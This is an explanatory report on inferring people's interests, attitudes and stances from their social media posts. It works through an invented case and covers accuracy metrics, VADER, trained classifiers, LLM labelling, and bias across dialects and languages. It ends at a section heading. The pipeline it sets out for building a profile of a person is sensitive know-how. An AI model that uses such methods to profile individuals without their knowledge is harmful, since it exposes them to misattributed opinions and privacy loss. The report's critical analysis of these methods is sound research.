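# Profiling individuals from their social media posts with text mining and sentiment analysis: methods, accuracy and privacy

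## What it means to profile a person from their posts

Profiling a person from their social media posts means using software to derive statements about them from what they have written, such as that they garden, lean left or dislike their bank. Most of the methods come from two fields, text mining and sentiment analysis. Hearst's *What Is Text Mining?* (2003) defines text mining as "the discovery by computer of new, previously unknown information" from written sources. Sentiment analysis, also called opinion mining, automatically extracts opinions and feelings from text. Its simplest output is polarity, a label or score that marks a text as positive, negative or neutral in tone.

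Hearst's *Untangling Text Data Mining* (1999) defines text mining narrowly. It excludes sorting texts into categories, because whoever wrote a text presumably knew what it was about. By that definition, profiling a person counts as text mining but labelling one post as negative does not, because a profile contains claims about the writer that appear in no single post. The writer may never have put these claims into words and may think they are false.

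The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines profiling as any automated use of personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", such as health, economic situation, interests, reliability or behaviour. The definition covers predicting these aspects as well as analysing them, so a prediction counts as profiling even if it is wrong. In this report, a profile is a set of statements about one person's interests, attitudes or traits, inferred from data about them.

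### From film reviews to individual people

Sentiment analysis of this kind took off in the early 2000s with reviews. Turney, in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, scored phrases by how much more strongly they were associated with the word "excellent" than with "poor", averaged the scores, and classified 74% of 410 reviews correctly. Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, in *Thumbs up?*, trained classifiers on film reviews and reached 82.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In 2010 O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues, in *From Tweets to Polls*, searched a billion Twitter messages for positive and negative words to track consumer confidence and Barack Obama's approval rating. In 2011 Tan, Jiang and colleagues, in *User-Level Sentiment Analysis Incorporating Social Networks*, classified the opinions of Twitter users rather than the sentiment of single tweets, arguing that many people who use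 opinion mining want to know what people think, and that single texts are only a means to that. These systems all needed a word list, seed words or labelled examples. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text, can sort posts without these, using categories described in a written instruction.

Pang and colleagues did not have to label the reviews they studied by hand, because the reviewers had already given star ratings. Tweets carry no such ratings, as *Twitter Opinion Topic Model* (2016) notes, so someone other than the writer usually has to decide what each tweet means.

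Profiling one person was riskier than measuring public opinion. O'Connor and colleagues acknowledged that their method misread many messages. For example, their word list counted the noun "will" as mildly positive, so the verb "will" produced thousands of false hits. They argued that over enough messages such errors "will cancel out". That is a fair defence for a national trend, although they noted in a footnote that errors may not cancel if some groups write in dialects that are harder to analyse. Errors can also easily fail to cancel for a single person. If someone is habitually sarcastic, the software errs in the same direction each time, and collecting more posts makes the wrong answer look more certain.

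### Five posts and seven steps

Take an invented person, Wendy Tull, who rents a flat in an invented English town. She has written or shared five posts:

1. A sarcastic post: "Forty minutes waiting for the number 9 bus. Fantastic service, as always."
2. A post about a policy: "Fenner Street closes to cars in May. My drive to work will be awful. Should have happened years ago."
3. A post about a hobby: "Nine tomato plants on one small balcony and I regret nothing."
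4. A reply to a shopkeeper, who had written that delivery vans need Fenner Street: "Fair point. That part worries me too."
5. A repost, without comment, of a newspaper headline: "Traders: Fenner Street closure will kill the town centre."

Wendy thinks the bus service is bad. She supports the street closure and has some doubts about deliveries. She shared the headline because she found it ridiculous.

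Turning these posts into a profile takes roughly seven steps. In the table, "target" means the person, thing, policy or claim that an opinion is about, and "stance" means whether the author supports, opposes or is neutral towards it, whatever the tone of the text.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Wendy's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect posts | An account name or search term | Posts with dates, sometimes with the messages they answer | Five posts; the shopkeeper's message may be missing |
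| Clean them | Raw posts | Text without duplicates, links or spam | Someone must decide whether post 5 counts as hers |
| Score tone | One cleaned post | A polarity label or score | Post 1 looks positive if "fantastic" counts at face value |
| Find the target | One post and its context | A target and a stance | Post 2: the closure, in favour. Post 4: no target without the shopkeeper's message |
| Combine posts | All the labels for one person | A summary for each topic | On the closure: one post for, one doubtful, one apparently against |
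| Infer traits | The summary, her wording, data on other people | Guesses at things she did not state | Lives in a flat; perhaps an age or a party |
| Act on the result | The profile | An advert, a recommendation, a decision | A garden-centre advert, or a place on a list of the closure's opponents |

Tone and target are text-level inferences, meaning that each is drawn from one text. From the combining step onward, the inferences are user-level, meaning that they are about a person and draw on many of that person's texts. Attribute inference is guessing a trait that someone did not state, such as age or political alignment.

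An LLM can do several of these steps at once. *SocialPersona* (2026) tests how well models can turn the text and images in a user's timeline into a structured profile of that user's interests. Across 171 ordinary users, the models identified broad interests but did worse on specific and recent ones. Combining the steps saves labour but can remove the intermediate labels that would show where a mistake occurred.

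Combining predictions from a person's posts helps when the errors are scattered, but it cannot correct an error that the person's habits produce every time. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), pooling a user's text-level predictions and giving more weight to those the model was confident about raised accuracy substantially.

### What a post says, what it implies and what its author believes

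Post 1 calls the bus service fantastic but implies the opposite, as the mention of forty minutes shows. Other sarcasm contains no such clue. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for their own sarcastic tweets and an explanation of each. One contributor submitted a tweet cheerfully thanking a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing, and explained that the writer had berated the contributor there. No reader could have learned that from the tweet.

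In post 2, Wendy's tone doesn't match her stance. She describes her drive to work as "awful" but still wants the closure. In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) found the same mismatch in tweets about pandemic lockdowns. Of the lockdown tweets they labelled, 6.4% mentioned homeschooling. Most of those came from exhausted parents, many of whom still supported the lockdowns.

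Their study also shows that implied opinions are much harder to label reliably than stated ones. Two of the researchers labelled each tweet and recorded how sure they were, using "very confident" only for opinions the text stated outright. When both were very confident, they agreed on almost every tweet. Neither was very confident about 61% of the lockdown tweets, and their agreement on those fell to 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

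Inferring what a person believes is a further step. Joseph and colleagues could check this inference because they had survey answers from the same 1,129 people. Respondents with neutral survey answers almost never came out as neutral from their tweets, partly because people seem to tweet about an issue once they have made up their minds. Wendy's repost has a related problem. It says that traders object to the closure, and many readers would infer that she objects too, but she does not.

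### How to count the errors

Suppose software sorts 100 posts about the Fenner Street closure by stance, and the true stances are known:

| True stance | Labelled against | Labelled neutral | Labelled for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Neutral | 9 | 59 | 2 | 70 |
| For | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 25 | 71 | 4 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct. The software labelled 25 posts "against" and 15 of them were, so precision for that class is 0.60. Recall is the share of true cases that the software flagged. It flagged 15 of the 20 posts that were "against", so recall is 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low if either is low. It is 0.67 for "against", 0.84 for "neutral" and only 0.29 for "for".

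Macro-F1 is the plain average of those three scores, which is 0.60 here. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) gives this as the common definition. It is a harsher measure than accuracy, the share of all posts labelled correctly, which is 76% in the table. A program that labelled every post neutral would reach 70% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.27.

Some papers calculate macro F1 differently. They average precision and recall over the classes, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages, which gives 0.62 for the table above. The difference between the two versions is small here, but *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) proved that it can reach 0.5 and can change which of two classifiers scores higher.

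When software produces scores rather than labels, researchers usually report a correlation, a number from -1 to 1 for how closely two quantities move together. Say five people rate their own mood at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and software scores them at 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. The correlation is 0.8. It is still 0.8 if you add ten points to every software score, although every score is then far too high. Correlations can also be measured across days instead of people. O'Connor and colleagues found one of 0.73 between Twitter sentiment about jobs and Gallup's index of economic confidence, but it doesn't show how accurately the software scored any one person.

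The base rate is how common a trait is in the population being studied, and it can change precision a great deal even when the software stays the same. In the study by Joseph and colleagues, about 30% of the people whose tweets looked pro-mask had given anti-mask answers in the survey, leaving neutral answers aside. The figure was this high partly because the researchers had deliberately sampled similar numbers from each side. In a rough reconstruction with 100 supporters and 100 opponents of masks, if readers label every supporter correctly but mistake 43 opponents for supporters, they end up with 143 apparent supporters, 30% of whom are opponents. Among all the survey's Twitter users, however, 66% were pro-mask and 15% anti-mask. In a group of 100 of those users, the same readers would mislabel only six or seven opponents, and about 9% of the apparent supporters would be wrong. Precision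 suffers when the trait being searched for is rare, because false alarms from the large group without it can outnumber the true cases.

### Agreeing with readers and agreeing with the author

All these measures need a set of answers to treat as true, and for posts these can be first-party or third-party labels. A first-party label is what the author says they felt, meant or believed. A third-party label is what another reader, human or machine, thinks the author felt, meant or believed. Third-party labels are easier to collect, and most training and test data consist of them. If three careful readers all label Wendy's repost "against the closure", software that gives the same label is scored as correct, even though Wendy would say the label is wrong.

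Third-party labels are the right standard for some questions, such as whether a post comes across as hateful, which depends partly on its readers. But a profile makes claims about the author.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotions people said their posts expressed with the emotions that other people and LLMs assigned to them. In the study, 123 people uploaded 729 of their own recent posts and ticked every emotion that each post expressed, from 27 emotions plus "neutral". Other people and five LLMs then labelled the same posts using the same instructions. Measured against the posters' own labels, human readers who shared the poster's age group, gender and race reached a macro-F1 of 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of these reached 0.28. The LLMs reached 0.40. They had higher recall than the similar readers (0.50 against 0.29)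 but the same precision (0.38). The LLMs also generally agreed with one another more than the human readers did, so agreement between labellers is poor evidence that they have understood the poster.

Sarcasm gives a similar result. Oprea and Magdy had three outside readers label tweets as sarcastic or not, and the majority label matched the tweet writers' own labels with an F-score of 0.616. Detection programs that had scored up to 0.874 on older datasets scored at most 0.364 on Oprea and Magdy's. Some of that drop probably reflects the base rate, since only about one in six tweets in the new dataset was sarcastic and at least one older dataset was evenly balanced.

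Tan and colleagues planned to have readers judge each user's opinions from their tweets, but gave up because the readers agreed too little. One tweet that cheered the Lakers basketball team with an expletive was labeled hostile. The researchers instead took most of their labels from users' names and self-written bios, such as one that read "obama lover". These labels reflected the users' own views much more closely, but the sample was made up of people with opinions strong enough to put in a bio.

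The programs that Oprea and Magdy tested predate LLMs, and the models in the emotion study date from 2023 and 2024, so current systems may well score higher. Better models can pick up hints that older ones missed, but Wendy reposted the headline without adding any words of her own, so they can't tell why she shared it unless something else she wrote reveals the reason.

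## Scoring whether a post is positive or negative

A program that scores tone takes the text of one post and returns its polarity (positive or negative). Some programs look words up in a list and adjust the result with hand-written rules. Others learn how much weight to give each word from posts that people have labelled. The newest approach is to prompt an LLM to score the post. All of them can handle "I love this café", but their results differ on sarcasm, negation, slang and mixed feelings, which are common in posts.

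### Word lists with rules

VADER (Valence Aware Dictionary for sEntiment Reasoning) is a well-known word-list program that is simple enough to work through by hand. To build it, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) collected more than 9,000 words, emoticons, abbreviations and slang terms and paid ten online workers to rate each one from -4 to 4. They dropped entries that averaged zero or on which the raters differed widely, which left about 7,500. The average rating of an entry is its valence: 0.9 for "okay", 1.9 for "good", 3.1 for "great" and -2.5 for "horrible". Hutto and Gilbert asked workers for the rating that "most other people" would choose, because this wording made the ratings agree more. A valence is therefore a guess about how readers in general take a word, regardless of who wrote it.

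To score a post, VADER looks up the valence of each word, changes some valences according to the words around them, and adds everything up. It then squeezes the total, x, into the range from -1 to 1:

score = x / √(x² + 15)

"The book was good" contains one listed word, so x is 1.9 and the score is 1.9 / √18.61, or 0.44. The *Python Code Example* in vaderSentiment's documentation gives the same result. For "not good", VADER multiplies the valence by -0.74, so x is -1.406 and the score is -0.34. The original paper gives the valence of "good" and describes the negation rule, but the factor of -0.74 and the formula come from the program's code, which Hutto, Klein and colleagues publish as *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*.

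The negation factor makes "not good" a little weaker than "good", which seems right. It works less well when the negated word is negative. "At least it isn't a horrible book" scores 0.43, almost the same as "The book was good", although it is weaker praise.

Hutto and Gilbert found their other rules by reading 800 strongly worded tweets. They then wrote variations on 30 tweets and asked people to rate them, to see how much each feature mattered. Capitals add 0.733 to the strength of a word if the rest of the post is not in capitals, an exclamation mark adds 0.292, and a word like "very" adds 0.293. In "Today SUX!", the word "sux" has a valence of -1.5. The capitals change this to -2.233 and the exclamation mark to -2.525, which gives the post a score of -0.55. The word "but" halves the valences of the words before it and raises those of the words after it by half. With this rule, "The food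 here is great, but the service is horrible" scores -0.49. Without it, the score would be 0.15, because "great" is stronger than "horrible".

These scores reflect how much praise or criticism a post contains. A post with four separate uses of "good" would score 0.89, but this is not a percentage or the probability that the post is positive. To turn scores into labels, Hutto and Gilbert counted anything above 0.05 as positive and anything below -0.05 as negative. vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* gives cut-offs of 0.5 and -0.5, which would make "The book was good" neutral. Two analysts who run VADER on the same posts can therefore report very different shares of positive ones if they use different cut-offs.

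Versions of the program also differ in how they handle emoji. The Python code by Hutto and colleagues discards any single-character item, including many standalone emoji, while the Rust version in Docs.rs' *vader_sentiment 0.1.0* loads a separate emoji list. The Python code also treats a hashtag such as "#BAD" as neutral unless someone removes the # first. Its main provision for sarcasm is an entry that scores the phrase "yeah right" at -2.

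### Classifiers trained on labelled posts

A trained classifier gets its word weights from examples. The simplest common kind is logistic regression. It adds up the weights w of the words in a post, plus a constant b, and converts the total z into a probability that the post is positive:

z = b + w₁ + w₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose a classifier scores Wendy's first post, the sarcastic one about waiting forty minutes for a bus. It gives "fantastic" a weight of 1.8, "waiting" -0.8, "minutes" -0.5 and everything else zero. Then z is 0.5 and p is 0.62, so the classifier labels the post positive.

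During training, the program subtracts p from the label a person gave the post, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and adds a small multiple of the difference to the weight of every word in the post. If someone labelled Wendy's post negative, the difference is -0.62. With a multiple of 0.1, "fantastic" drops from 1.80 to 1.74 and "waiting" from -0.80 to -0.86. After training on thousands of complaints about public transport, the weights might be 1.2, -1.3 and -0.9. Then z is -1.0 and p is 0.27, so the program correctly classifies the post as negative.

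The model has not learned to detect sarcasm, though. It would give the same 0.27 to "Only two minutes waiting, fantastic service", because the weighted words are the same.

Negation causes a similar problem. If "good" has a weight of 1.2 and "not" has a weight of -0.4, "not good" gets a 0.69 probability of being positive. The usual fix is to give pairs of words their own weights. A weight of -1.9 for the pair "not good" lowers the probability to 0.25, but the classifier needs enough examples of each pair to learn its weight. For three labels, the program computes a separate total for each label and raises e to the power of each total. It then divides each result by the sum of all three to get that label's probability.

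More recent classifiers replace word counts with a transformer, a neural network that represents each word based on the words around it. It can represent "good" differently after "not" than alone, so the classifier no longer needs a separate weight for every pair of words. The last step is still a weighted sum that is converted to a probability.

A trained classifier's accuracy depends on where its training examples came from. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media*, trained a word-weight classifier on StockTwits, a site where investors tag their own posts as bullish or bearish. Its accuracy was 83.1% on other StockTwits posts but 19.1 percentage points lower on Twitter posts about Bitcoin. A version that used both words and emoji lost 13.1 points. One that used only emoji started lower, at 73.8%, but lost 3.5 points.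 Within finance, at least, emoji seem to keep their tone from one site to another better than words do. Some of the loss may come from the labels, because investors labelled their own StockTwits posts, while an LLM, GPT-5, labelled the Twitter posts and humans checked a sample.

### Large language models given an instruction

To score tone with an LLM, an analyst writes an instruction that names the allowed labels and, ideally, defines them. Software sends the instruction and the post to the model, which computes the probability of each possible continuation. The software then picks one, such as "negative", and records it as the label. If it picks among the probable continuations at random, repeated runs can give different labels.

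When writing the instruction for the model, the analyst has to decide whether "positive" describes the words or the poster's mood, whether "mixed" is an allowed answer, and whether a quoted headline counts. If the instruction doesn't specify these, the scores will depend on the model's defaults.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, measured how clearer instructions affected agreement on whether texts discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Agreement among three human coders (Krippendorff's alpha) was about 0.27 with a short set of rules and rose to 0.64 with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Several recent LLMs then agreed with the humans at between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions, perhaps because they could not follow them reliably.

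### The same posts through each method

The table adds two invented posts to Wendy's five, one for slang and one for emoji. The VADER column follows from its word list and rules. The classifier column assumes single-word weights learned from general tweets. The LLM column gives the answers expected from a capable current model, and any real use would need to test them.

| Post | VADER | Word-weight classifier | LLM |
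|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sarcasm: "Fantastic service, as always" after a forty-minute wait | Positive, because of "fantastic" | Depends on whether "waiting" and "minutes" appeared in complaints | Negative, because the wait contradicts the praise |
| 2. Mixed feelings: an "awful" drive, but the closure "should have happened years ago" | Negative, because of "awful" | Probably negative | Negative or mixed, depending on the allowed labels |
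| 3. Negation: "I regret nothing" | Negative, because of "regret" | Probably negative | Positive |
| 4. A concession: "Fair point. That part worries me too" | "Fair" and "worries" pull in opposite directions | Near the middle | Mildly negative or mixed |
| 5. Quoted text: the closure "will kill the town centre" | Negative, because of "kill" | Negative | Negative for the headline; Wendy's own mood is unknown |
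| Slang: "The new bus seats are sick" | Negative, because of "sick" | Depends on how the training posts used "sick" | Positive |
| Emoji: "Number 9 is late again", then a heart | Neutral if the version ignores the heart | Probably positive if hearts usually came with praise | Negative, taking the heart as ironic |

VADER scores post 3 wrongly because "nothing" comes after the sentiment word. "Nothing" is on its list of negating words, but the program only checks for negation in the three words before a sentiment word. A programmer could add a rule for this, but sarcasm is harder to fix with a rule because a satisfied passenger might also write "fantastic service".

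The reason all three methods fail on post 5 is different. The label "negative" fairly describes the headline and is wrong only if someone treats it as Wendy's mood.

### Accuracy on tweets and agreement between people

Hutto and Gilbert tested VADER on 4,200 tweets and reported an F1 of 0.96, against 0.84 for individual human raters. The comparison favored VADER over any one person with individual tastes, because the correct answer for each tweet was the average rating of 20 people and VADER's word list is made of average ratings from workers with the same training. The researchers had also written 200 of the tweets specifically to test the kind of rules VADER uses. When they compared the strength of sentiment instead of the label, VADER and the individual raters were about equal, with correlations of 0.881 and 0.888.

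More recently, *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on the same language tasks, including labelling 45 English tweets by sentiment. Some of the models were embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers. The standard procedure in the study's benchmark is to train a simple classifier on those numbers, using labelled examples from the same dataset. Other models were LLMs that received only the instructions given to the human annotators.

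| Method | Tweets | Match with the reference labels | People on the same tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER (Hutto and Gilbert) | 4,200 | F1 of 0.96 | Individual raters: F1 of 0.84 |
| Best of 13 embedding models (El Assadi and colleagues) | 45 | 90.9% accuracy | Two annotators agreed on 62.2% |
| Nine LLMs with instructions (El Assadi and colleagues) | 45 | 65.6% to 75.6% accuracy | Two annotators agreed on 62.2% |

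The two annotators gave the same label to 28 of the 45 tweets. Cohen's and Fleiss's kappa (κ) are measures of agreement that, like Krippendorff's alpha, allow for luck:

κ = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

El Assadi and colleagues report a κ of 0.41 in their agreement analysis, but 0.48 in one caption. With observed agreement of 0.622, a κ of 0.41 implies chance agreement of about 0.36.

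A model can match 90.9% of the labels even when two people agree so little, because κ compares one annotator with another, whereas accuracy compares a model with the dataset's existing labels. If whoever made the dataset consistently labelled polite thanks as neutral, a classifier trained on examples from it can learn to do the same. Two annotators who have never seen those examples will each decide for themselves what counts as neutral, and so will an LLM given the same short instructions. This probably explains much of the gap between the best embedding model and the LLMs. El Assadi and colleagues warn that high scores on tasks where people disagree may come from reproducing labelling patterns, without any better understanding of the text.

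The sample is also so small that one tweet changes a score by 2.2 percentage points. The 95% interval for the annotators' raw agreement is about 48% to 75%, calculated with the method the researchers used for their other intervals. The researchers put human accuracy at 84.4%, with an interval of 71.2% to 92.3%. That interval includes the best model's score, so the test cannot establish that the model beat people.

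The published 84.4% cannot be the two annotators' average accuracy. They disagreed on 17 tweets, and at most one of them could match the reference label on each, so their average could not have exceeded 81.1%. The figure may be one annotator's score. Both annotators also helped write the study and had experience in language technology, so the result may not carry over to ordinary readers.

The LLMs in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But on tweets that two careful readers would label differently, a higher score mainly means that the model has matched one reader's labeling habits.

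### Where LLMs and people disagree

Nakamura and colleagues looked at whether models and people have trouble classifying the same texts. They took classification tasks from 14 political science studies, drew 100 texts from each, and had three human coders and 13 LLMs classify them using the same rules. For each text, they set aside one human coder's answer, checked whether the other two coders agreed, and compared the LLMs' answers with the one set aside.

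In the seven tasks on which people agreed more, the LLMs matched the held-out human about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66% of the time when they did not. In the other seven tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%. The LLMs therefore disagreed with the held-out human about two to three times as often when the other two people disagreed.

That does not mean that most disagreements fall on ambiguous texts. In the more reliable tasks, pairs of humans agreed on about 87% of texts on average. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that around two thirds of the disagreements between LLMs and people were on texts where the other two humans had agreed, because there were many more such texts. Some of these may still be ambiguous, since two people can agree by chance.

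The task closest to scoring the polarity of tweets was identifying emotive rhetoric. On average, any two of the three humans agreed on 53% of texts, which was no better than chance. Polarity is often easier to judge than emotive rhetoric, but the result is a reason to be wary of assuming the model is wrong whenever it disagrees with a human label.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between different LLMs to find texts that need human review. The models also disagreed much more on texts that the humans disagreed on. In the more reliable tasks, the models' disagreement rose from 0.075 to 0.250, on a scale where 0 means all models agree and 0.5 means they divide evenly.

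Running one model many times seems to be a poorer way to detect that readers would disagree about a post. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, asked four LLMs to label the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times per comment, and compared the spread of answers with the spread among human readers. The correlation was only 0.20 to 0.24, against 0.47 for a smaller model trained on labelled comments from the same collection. An LLM can give the same answer every time to a comment that people read in several ways.

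The LLMs did best on emotions people tend to name outright, such as gratitude and love, and poorly on ones readers must infer from context, such as approval. Three of the four also leaned negative, assigning disapproval 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did and "neutral" 12 to 14 points less often. In a profile, this could make an ordinary user look habitually disapproving.

### Differences between languages, dialects and groups

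Some of the largest measured differences are between languages. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) used tweets in 12 languages, with each tweet labelled positive, negative or neutral by three people. They trained classifiers using four ways of handling disagreement between the labellers and tested the classifiers against the majority label. The table shows the best result for eight of the languages.

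| Language | Training tweets | Agreement between labellers (κ) | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 15,360 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 1,300 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 11,207 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Kinyarwanda | 2,615 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | 5,667 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Xitsonga | 662 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Twi | 3,043 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Oromo | 1,749 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

More training data helps, but it does not explain all the differences in the table. Amharic has fewer training tweets than Oromo but scores twice as high. Agreement between labellers does not explain the differences either, since Kinyarwanda scores far higher than Twi despite a lower κ.

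Some of the differences between methods probably arose because training failed. For Mozambican Portuguese, the standard approach of learning from majority labels scored 0.265. A program that labelled every tweet neutral would get the same score. Because 66% of the tweets are neutral, its F1 would be 0.795 for that class and zero for the other two, which averages 0.265. The standard approach's scores for Nigerian Pidgin, Kinyarwanda and Yorùbá are also very close to what a program would get by giving every tweet the same label.

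Even when training works, performance can vary between sentiment classes within a language. In the Amharic data, where two thirds of the tweets are negative, the F1 score was 0.845 for negative tweets and 0.377 for neutral ones. This matters for profiling because labelling a neutral post as positive or negative attributes an opinion to the user that the post didn't express.

LLMs seem to have narrowed some of the gaps between languages. El Assadi and colleagues tested sentiment labelling on 40 texts in each of four languages. In Arabic, the best embedding model matched 77.5% of the reference labels, compared with 85.5% to 95.0% for the nine LLMs and 95.0% for a human annotator. The LLMs' scores varied most in Russian, from 64.0% for Mistral Small to 92.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 scored 100% in English, 92.5% in Arabic and Norwegian, and 87.5% in Russian.

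These figures do not isolate the effect of language, because the texts differed too. The Russian ones were news articles, many of them based on neutral press releases, and annotators had to label each one positive or negative. GPT-5's gap between English and Russian amounts to only five texts out of 40. Still, an analyst who chose a model by its English score could get poor results in Russian, where the choice of model mattered much more.

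Dialect can cause errors before tone scoring starts. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), found that software for identifying languages and parsing grammar did worse on tweets in African American English than on tweets associated with white writers. If a cleaning step keeps only what the software recognises as English, it will discard more of the posts in African American English, and profiles of those writers will rest on less evidence.

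Sentiment scores can also vary with the race or gender of the person a sentence mentions. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) tested 219 systems on sentences that differed only in a name or a word indicating race or gender. Several systems consistently scored emotion as slightly more intense for one group.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave LLMs texts in African American English and in Standard American English and asked about the people who might have written them. The models associated speakers of African American English with more negative traits, even though nobody had mentioned race. The study tested how models judge writers, so it does not give an error rate for polarity. But an LLM that does several profiling steps at once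 judges both the tone of a post and its writer, and a correct tone label would not reveal a prejudiced judgement of the writer.

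## Finding what an opinion is about and which side the author takes

Suppose one of Wendy's neighbours posts, "Closing Fenner Street is harsh on drivers, miserable for anyone with a van, and necessary." Like Wendy's post about her drive to work, this is negative in tone but supports the closure. A program that treats negative tone as opposition will wrongly classify the neighbour as an opponent, and it will tend to misclassify anyone who is frank about the drawbacks of things they support.

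Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, measured how well a tweet's tone predicts the writer's stance. They had people label 4,163 tweets for tone and, separately, for whether the writer supported or opposed one of five targets, such as atheism or the legalisation of abortion. They then used the human tone labels to simulate a perfect tone classifier. For each target, they treated positive tone as either support or opposition, whichever worked better. Treating it as opposition can make sense for atheism, because a tweet praising God is positive in tone but against the target. Even so, the F1 score for the two sides averaged only 53.1 out of 100 across the targets.

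One reason is that in about a third of the tweets, the tone reflected the writer's opinion of something other than the target. For example, one tweet called Jeb Bush the only sane candidate among the Republicans. It is positive about Bush but suggests a low opinion of Donald Trump, who was running against him.

### The five parts of an opinion

*Many Facets of Sentiment Analysis* (Liu, 2017) defines an opinion as having five parts, (e, a, s, h, t). The entity e is what the opinion is about, such as a product, person, event or policy. The aspect a is a part or attribute of that entity, or GENERAL if the opinion is about the whole. The sentiment s is positive, negative, neutral or a rating. The holder h is whoever has the opinion, and t is when they expressed it.

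Say Wendy posts this on 3 June 2026: "New seats on the number 9 are lovely. Shame it never turns up on time. My brother still swears by it." The post contains three opinions:

| Entity | Aspect | Sentiment | Holder | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number 9 bus | Seats | Positive | Wendy | 3 June 2026 |
| Number 9 bus | Punctuality | Negative | Wendy | 3 June 2026 |
| Number 9 bus | GENERAL | Positive | Wendy's brother | 3 June 2026 |

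If the record left out the aspect, Wendy's two opinions would cancel out and she would seem indifferent to the bus. The record also needs the holder, because otherwise her brother's loyalty would be attributed to her. The traders hold the opinion in the headline she reposted, so the record does not show Wendy's own view.

To fill in the table, software has to work out that "the number 9" and "it" are the same bus, and that "never turns up on time" is about punctuality even though the word "punctuality" doesn't appear. It also has to ignore sentiment words that express no opinion about the entity. Liu gives the example of a reviewer who wants a camera that takes good photos, where "good" doesn't praise any camera.

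Policies are harder to fit into this scheme than products. Liu notes that if someone hates a proposed property tax increase, an analyst can treat the increase as an entity or as an aspect of the local government that proposed it. The same choice arises with the Fenner Street closure. If the analyst treats the closure as an aspect of the council, everyone who dislikes it is recorded as having a negative opinion of part of the council's work, and someone summarizing the results carelessly could report that as hostility to the council.

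The five parts also leave out conditions. Liu suggests that a more detailed analysis record the reason for an opinion and any qualifier that limits it, as in "too small for a tall person". In her reply to the shopkeeper, Wendy was worried only about deliveries. If the record leaves out that limit, she seems to oppose the closure.

### Aspect-based sentiment analysis

Aspect-based sentiment analysis extracts such records from text. It is needed because an overall label hides mixed views. As Liu (2015) points out in *Aspect Sentiment Classification*, someone who writes a positive review may not like every aspect of the product.

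*Dependency Reasoning for Aspect Sentiment Quadruple Prediction* (2026) uses an LLM for a current version of the task, which is to extract four items for each opinion: the words that name the aspect, a category from a fixed list, the words that express the opinion, and the polarity. The model is instructed to find the opinion words first, then follow the grammatical links from those words to whatever they describe, writing "NULL" if there is no link. Finally, it chooses the polarity and the category. For the first sentence of Wendy's bus post, the result might be "seats", comfort, "lovely" and positive.

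The four items do not include who holds the opinion or when they expressed it. This matters little for product reviews, because reviewers mostly give their own opinions and the website records the date. On social media, people often quote, repost or describe other people's opinions, so anyone building a profile also needs to identify the holder.

### Stance towards a chosen target

Aspect-based analysis finds out what a text expresses opinions about. In stance detection, the analyst chooses the target beforehand and asks which side the author is on. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, write the task as a function of the target t and the text u:

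ŷ = f(t, u), where ŷ is favour, against or neutral

Mohammad and others set this task for tweets in a 2016 competition at SemEval, a series of shared tests for language software. The text doesn't have to mention the target, and *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024) lists this as one of the differences from aspect-based analysis. About 67% of the tweets that Mohammad and colleagues collected on the legalisation of abortion did not contain "abortion", "pro-life" or "pro-choice". People wrote about women's rights or unborn babies instead, and readers inferred their views on legalisation from that.

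Because the function takes both a text and a target, the same text can get a different label for each target. Wendy's second post was "Fenner Street closes to cars in May. My drive to work will be awful. Should have happened years ago."

| Target | Stance in Wendy's post |
|---|---|
| Closing Fenner Street to cars | Favour |
| Keeping Fenner Street open to cars | Against |
| The town council | Unclear: she likes the decision but thinks it came years late |
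| The number 9 bus | Neutral, because the post isn't about it |

A stance label is therefore ambiguous without the exact wording of its target. If a profile stores "against" under "Fenner Street", a reader can't tell whether Wendy opposed the closure or the traffic.

### Unfamiliar targets, claims and replies

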